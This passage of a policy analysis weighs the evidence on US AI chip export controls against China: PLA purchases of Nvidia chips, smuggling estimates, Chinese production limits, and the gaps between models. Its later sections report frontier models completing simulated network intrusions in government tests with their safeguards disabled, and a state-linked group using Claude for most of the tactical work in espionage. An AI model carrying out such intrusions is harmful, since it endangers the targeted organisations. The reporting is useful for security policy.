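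If officials cannot tell which chips will help the PLA, even a purely military policy will hurt civilian firms, so economic damage does not prove an economic motive. Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead is a better reason for critics to suspect one, because it has no obvious limit short of general technological dominance.

China has retaliated in a way that harms the US military. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths and magnets made from them. Triolo points out that all American missile guidance systems contain such magnets, and he doubts that China will ever license them for US military use. He quotes a senior Chinese trade official who said in October 2025 that China could not have its rare earths "coming back to us in missile guidance systems".

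### A stronger Chinese chip industry

Some critics accept the military aim but argue that the controls defeat it. Early on, one industry commenter told BIS that the 2022 rule had significantly boosted Chinese suppliers of chipmaking materials. BIS acknowledged that Chinese companies might fill gaps in the market, but said it had targeted "key gateway items" that China needed and did not make.

According to Triolo, those gaps can close because a Chinese chip factory that cannot buy American machines has to use Chinese ones, and the toolmakers improve by solving problems on its production line. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* says the controls' main effect is to speed up the adoption of Chinese equipment and products. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that controls on chips and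 hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI.

Supporters of the chip controls, including the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), answer that the Communist Party's drive for technological self-reliance is older than the controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* adds that China advanced rapidly in solar cells and electric vehicles, where the United States imposed no export controls. These examples show that China does not need controls to push it to develop its own technology, but they do not show how fast its chip industry would have grown if Chinese factories could still have bought any American machine they wanted.

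### Selling chips to keep China dependent

Huang and David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, concluded from the self-reliance argument that the United States should keep selling China chips somewhat behind the best. Developers write their software around Nvidia's chips and programming tools, so switching to another maker takes work. Huang said that AI should run best on "the American tech stack", and that this required reaching developers in China, where he says about half of the world's developers are. He compared the chip ban to China's limits on rare earths, which had pushed American industry to seek independence as quickly as possible.

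Bresnick replies that China is already pursuing both options. It has told data-centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, while its leading AI companies keep using American chips abroad. He argues that pausing the controls would not change this, because China knows the United States could restrict sales again. According to Triolo, officials in Beijing also reacted badly to American talk of keeping China "addicted" and probably told companies not to buy the H20.

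AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* questions whether dependence on chips would bring wider influence, since a large share of the chip market does not automatically carry over to models and applications. DeepSeek trained on Nvidia chips and still competes with American developers.

Huang's two main arguments also conflict. If the PLA will not rely on American chips because the supply could stop, Chinese companies have the same reason to look for replacements, so their dependence on American chips is unlikely to last.

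Critics differ on what should replace the present rules. Kumar would abandon the chip controls and focus on American research, energy and immigration. Triolo would keep some controls but return to a sliding scale, perhaps setting the limit at Nvidia's Rubin generation, due in late 2026, or its Feynman generation, planned for 2028. China could then buy the H200 freely, and the US government could concentrate on policing a few of the newest chips.

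Without limits on quantity, however, Chinese developers could make up for older chips by linking more of them. They would mostly need more electricity and money, and Kumar thinks China has enough of both. Bresnick wants stricter controls and better enforcement, but he too describes the controls as a delaying tactic that gives the Pentagon time. He and Triolo disagree largely about how much delay the controls can still achieve, and whether it is worth the lost sales and the risk to the supply of magnets.

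## What the evidence shows on the points in dispute

### American chips in PLA purchasing records

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes notices of many of its smaller purchases, and most of what outsiders know about its use of AI comes from those notices. A tender shows that a unit wants something, and a contract award shows that it has chosen a supplier, though not that the goods arrived. A research paper shows what military researchers have tried or would like to try. Showing that the PLA has fielded a system requires evidence that ordinary units use it, and very little such evidence is public.

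CSET's *Silicon Twist* (2022) identified 24 contracts for 97 AI chips among 66,000 PLA purchase records from 2020. American companies had designed nearly all of the chips, and the study found no orders for high-end Chinese ones. CSET thought that probably none of the chips needed an export licence at the time, so the study mainly shows what the PLA preferred when it could choose freely. CSET recommended new controls based on a chip's technical features rather than its buyer, which is roughly what BIS introduced later that year. It also warned that a complete embargo could damage the American chip industry.

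The PLA kept asking for American chips after the controls began. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records for the data company WireScreen. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports that these records contain 540 requests for specific models between 2019 and 2025, nearly half for the A100 or A800. But exporters could sell the A100 freely until October 2022 and the A800 until November 2023, so some of these requests were for chips that were still legal to export.

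Not all of the demand is for AI either. The units involved included some that simulate nuclear explosions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*, which summarises a New York Times report on the same records. One cybersecurity unit wanted A100 servers to run a password-cracking program.

Costello concludes that the controls caused friction and shortages but did not stop the PLA from getting chips. Military buyers turned to shell companies and firms that rent out computing power, and some sellers hid American chips inside servers described as Chinese. C4ADS (2026), a Washington organisation that investigates illicit trade, found completed purchases of at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The buyers were universities and research institutes, most with ties to the government and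 the defence industry. These purchases are better evidence than a tender that chips were delivered, but weaker evidence that the military used them.

McFaul and Bresnick found that the PLA made hundreds of requests for advanced American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In July 2024, one unit wanted 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to offer Nvidia V100s or A100s. They say that they cannot tell from the records how many American chips the PLA uses, and that many tenders require Chinese technology.

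These studies make it very likely that some restricted American chips reach military users, despite Jensen Huang's claim that the PLA would avoid American chips. But most individual records are for small quantities, which supports the critics' point that a military needs few chips.

### DeepSeek in the PLA

The evidence on Chinese AI models is also mostly about what the PLA wants. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months. None was for a major weapons system. The researchers think many were for trials or prototypes, and they could not tell whether any led to a working system.

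The PLA took up DeepSeek's models quickly in 2025. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents for tools built on them from about six months of that year. The procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, so these documents represent a small share of military purchasing. McFaul and Bresnick describe requests for DeepSeek-based systems to control groups of unmanned vehicles, analyse flight paths and support propaganda. A unit in Anhui wanted a cyber training range that could use DeepSeek for "intelligent attack".

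Chinese military researchers disagree about how useful these models are. According to the Jamestown Foundation, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology praise DeepSeek's efficiency and expect it to help with electronic warfare. Others complain of unstable results, including overly aggressive choices of targets, and experts at an army academy consider DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small autonomous platforms. The clearest case of actual use is in engineering, where a senior designer who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek.

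The PLA may not need American chips to run these models. One of the largest contract winners, Shanxi 100 Trust, builds its systems mainly on Huawei processors. A Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025) also found PLA affiliates using Huawei chips, though Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen. American chips matter more for training, because DeepSeek used them to train its models.

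The PLA often settles for small models. The laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s wanted to run DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B, which have 70 billion and 32 billion parameters and were already well below the frontier. DeepSeek-70B was probably built on Llama, an open model from the American company Meta, and fits on two H100s at 16 bits per parameter. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the PLA benefits from civilian AI, but does not show that it depends on the best models.

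### Whether the newest model matters

The US military has openly adopted commercial frontier models. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In December it opened GenAI.mil, a site that gives its staff access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that US forces had used Anthropic's Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but it did not report what the model contributed. The contracts and the report show that commanders want these models, but not how much the models improve their forces' performance in combat.

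The best-known figure for a military benefit comes from an older kind of AI. Probasco reported in 2024 that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, could do targeting work with about 20 people that had taken more than 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. At the time, Maven relied mostly on computer vision and on software that combines data from many sources. The comparison is rough because much else had changed in twenty years, but it suggests that a military can gain a great deal from AI without a frontier model, as the critics who stress adoption would expect. The PLA also wants AI for translation, summaries and routine drafting, which probably don't need the newest model either.

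In cyber operations, by contrast, the best public models have improved quickly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a test by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that used a realistic simulated attack on a company's network. Over the eighteen months to early 2026, the best public models went from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, a nearly sixfold increase in steps completed, though none finished it. A full attempt cost about £65.

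By July 2026 the strongest American models could usually finish a similar test. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared them with Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In the other, models had to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, a widely used piece of browser software.

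| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete intrusions in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |
| Browser flaws exploited to the most severe outcome, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |

An older or weaker model clearly would not have done as well here. This is the best public evidence that frontier models add to a country's power, and it comes from government testers rather than companies selling models. But the simulated network had weak defences, and the testers turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Britain's cyber centre also noted that current models leave many signs of their activity when they attack, which helps defenders notice them. The results do not show that a model could break into a well-defended military network.

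In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it attributed to the Chinese state, using Claude to try to spy on about thirty organisations. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, but only a few intrusions succeeded, and the operators had to check its output because some of the results were made up. The case supports the government's worry about cyber operations, but it also shows a limit of the chip controls, because the group used an American model over the internet and needed no advanced chips in China.

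In June 2026 the Commerce Department tried to control models directly. It ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. They returned on 1 July. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the reported reason was cyber capability, since Anthropic had said that a preview model had on its own found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser.

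The order covered only Anthropic's two most advanced models, so officials evidently believed that these posed a risk that older models did not. That supports the second premise of the government's case, at least for cyber operations. But the order was a precaution and does not show how large the risk was, and it applied to allies as much as to China. The same department had recently approved large chip sales to Chinese companies, which is hard to reconcile with that concern.

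### How much computing power China has

The United States has far more AI computing power than China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Estimates for China are less certain than those for the United States. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

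Market share figures can make Chinese chipmakers look stronger than they are, because the figures cover only China, where Nvidia cannot legally sell its best chips. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* reports that Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million of the roughly 4 million AI cards sold there in 2025. That share is based on the number of cards, regardless of their power, and Nvidia still led with 55 percent. TrendForce (2026) expects Chinese companies to take nearly 90 percent of the country's high-end market this year. But Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

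China's main shortage is in memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of AI processors a year if they devoted all their advanced capacity to the task. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which BIS restricted in December 2024 and which China is only beginning to make. Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and will get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these estimates put Huawei's output of computing power at about 1 percent of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it got from Chinese suppliers, it would reach about 11 percent.

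This is strong evidence that China will not replace American chips through at least 2028, but it is a forecast, and its accuracy depends on how fast Chinese memory makers improve. It does not show whether the controls will give China a stronger chip industry in the 2030s.

Licensed sales have made little difference so far. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that the January 2026 rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of all the chips China could make in a year. But *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November.

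### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China through the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch combined two estimates to reach the figure. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of black-market dealers in China by their likely sales. The greatest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch assumed could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. An earlier estimate for ChinaTalk was somewhat lower, at 452,000 H100-equivalents, but well within Epoch's range.

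Some of the smuggling allegations are in dispute. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia initially could not find about 50,000 of them. These make up more than a third of the computing power on Epoch's list of missing chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Nvidia later said it located "substantially" all of them. Epoch had allowed that none of them might have reached China.

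SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, gives a higher figure. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that the firm's data showed more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China, measured by the electricity they use and excluding the weaker chips Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. Grunewald says the servers in one smuggling case would need over 100 megawatts, and Epoch puts that case at about 80,000 chips. At the same ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would be roughly 1.2 million chips. Epoch's central estimate was 466,000 smuggled chips, though only through 2025.

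*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) sets out some of SemiAnalysis's evidence on chip smuggling. China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending there. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was shipped, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. Ordinary servers, which are legal to export, account for part of the gap. But servers from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests that many contain AI chips. These statistics make large-scale smuggling very likely, but they do not confirm the total of 1.5 gigawatts, which is based on a database that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers.

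Chinese companies also rent restricted chips abroad, which was generally legal until the November 2026 rule. Megaspeed, for example, rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. If so, China's models are as much evidence of gaps in the controls as of what the controls themselves do. Patel and colleagues defend renting, arguing that the United States can monitor what Chinese developers do on rented chips and cut them off almost instantly, which it cannot do with chips in China.

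### Reading the gap between models

Estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind US models depend heavily on the measure. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state press, put the performance gap at around 3 percent in October. In November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. A small difference in average scores can hide a large one on difficult tasks, as suggested by Kimi K3, which completed an intrusion in only one of ten attempts.

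A nine-month lag could matter in cyber operations, though it would hardly matter for translating documents or recognising vehicles. In the British test, the number of steps the best models completed rose nearly sixfold in eighteen months. At a steady rate, that is about 2.4 times in nine months, so a model nine months behind would complete roughly 40 percent as many steps as the best one.

The effect of the controls is the difference between today's nine-month gap and the gap that would exist without them. Nobody can observe the second gap, so the small size of today's gap doesn't prove that the controls have failed, though critics often cite it as proof. The controls could be responsible for all nine months, if Chinese developers would otherwise have caught up, or for none of them, if those developers would have been nine months behind anyway.

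The gap also stays small for several reasons that are consistent with chips being important. Chinese developers reportedly train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation, which lets them copy some abilities cheaply. They also still use American chips. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) found that only two of the Chinese models it counted were trained on Chinese chips. Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, according to Chinese financing documents that Grunewald cites and Moonshot disputes.

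Supporters face the same problem when they credit the controls for the American lead. The United States was ahead before the controls began in 2022, and its companies have much more money. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Chinese companies might therefore have bought far fewer chips than American ones even without the controls.

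Black-market prices are better evidence that the controls have an effect. Epoch AI found that smuggled servers could sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Downing (2026) reported in November, in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips cost $2.8 million on the black market. Buyers would not pay such a premium if they could get enough chips legally, so the controls limit how much computing power Chinese companies can afford. The prices don't show how many months this sets them back.
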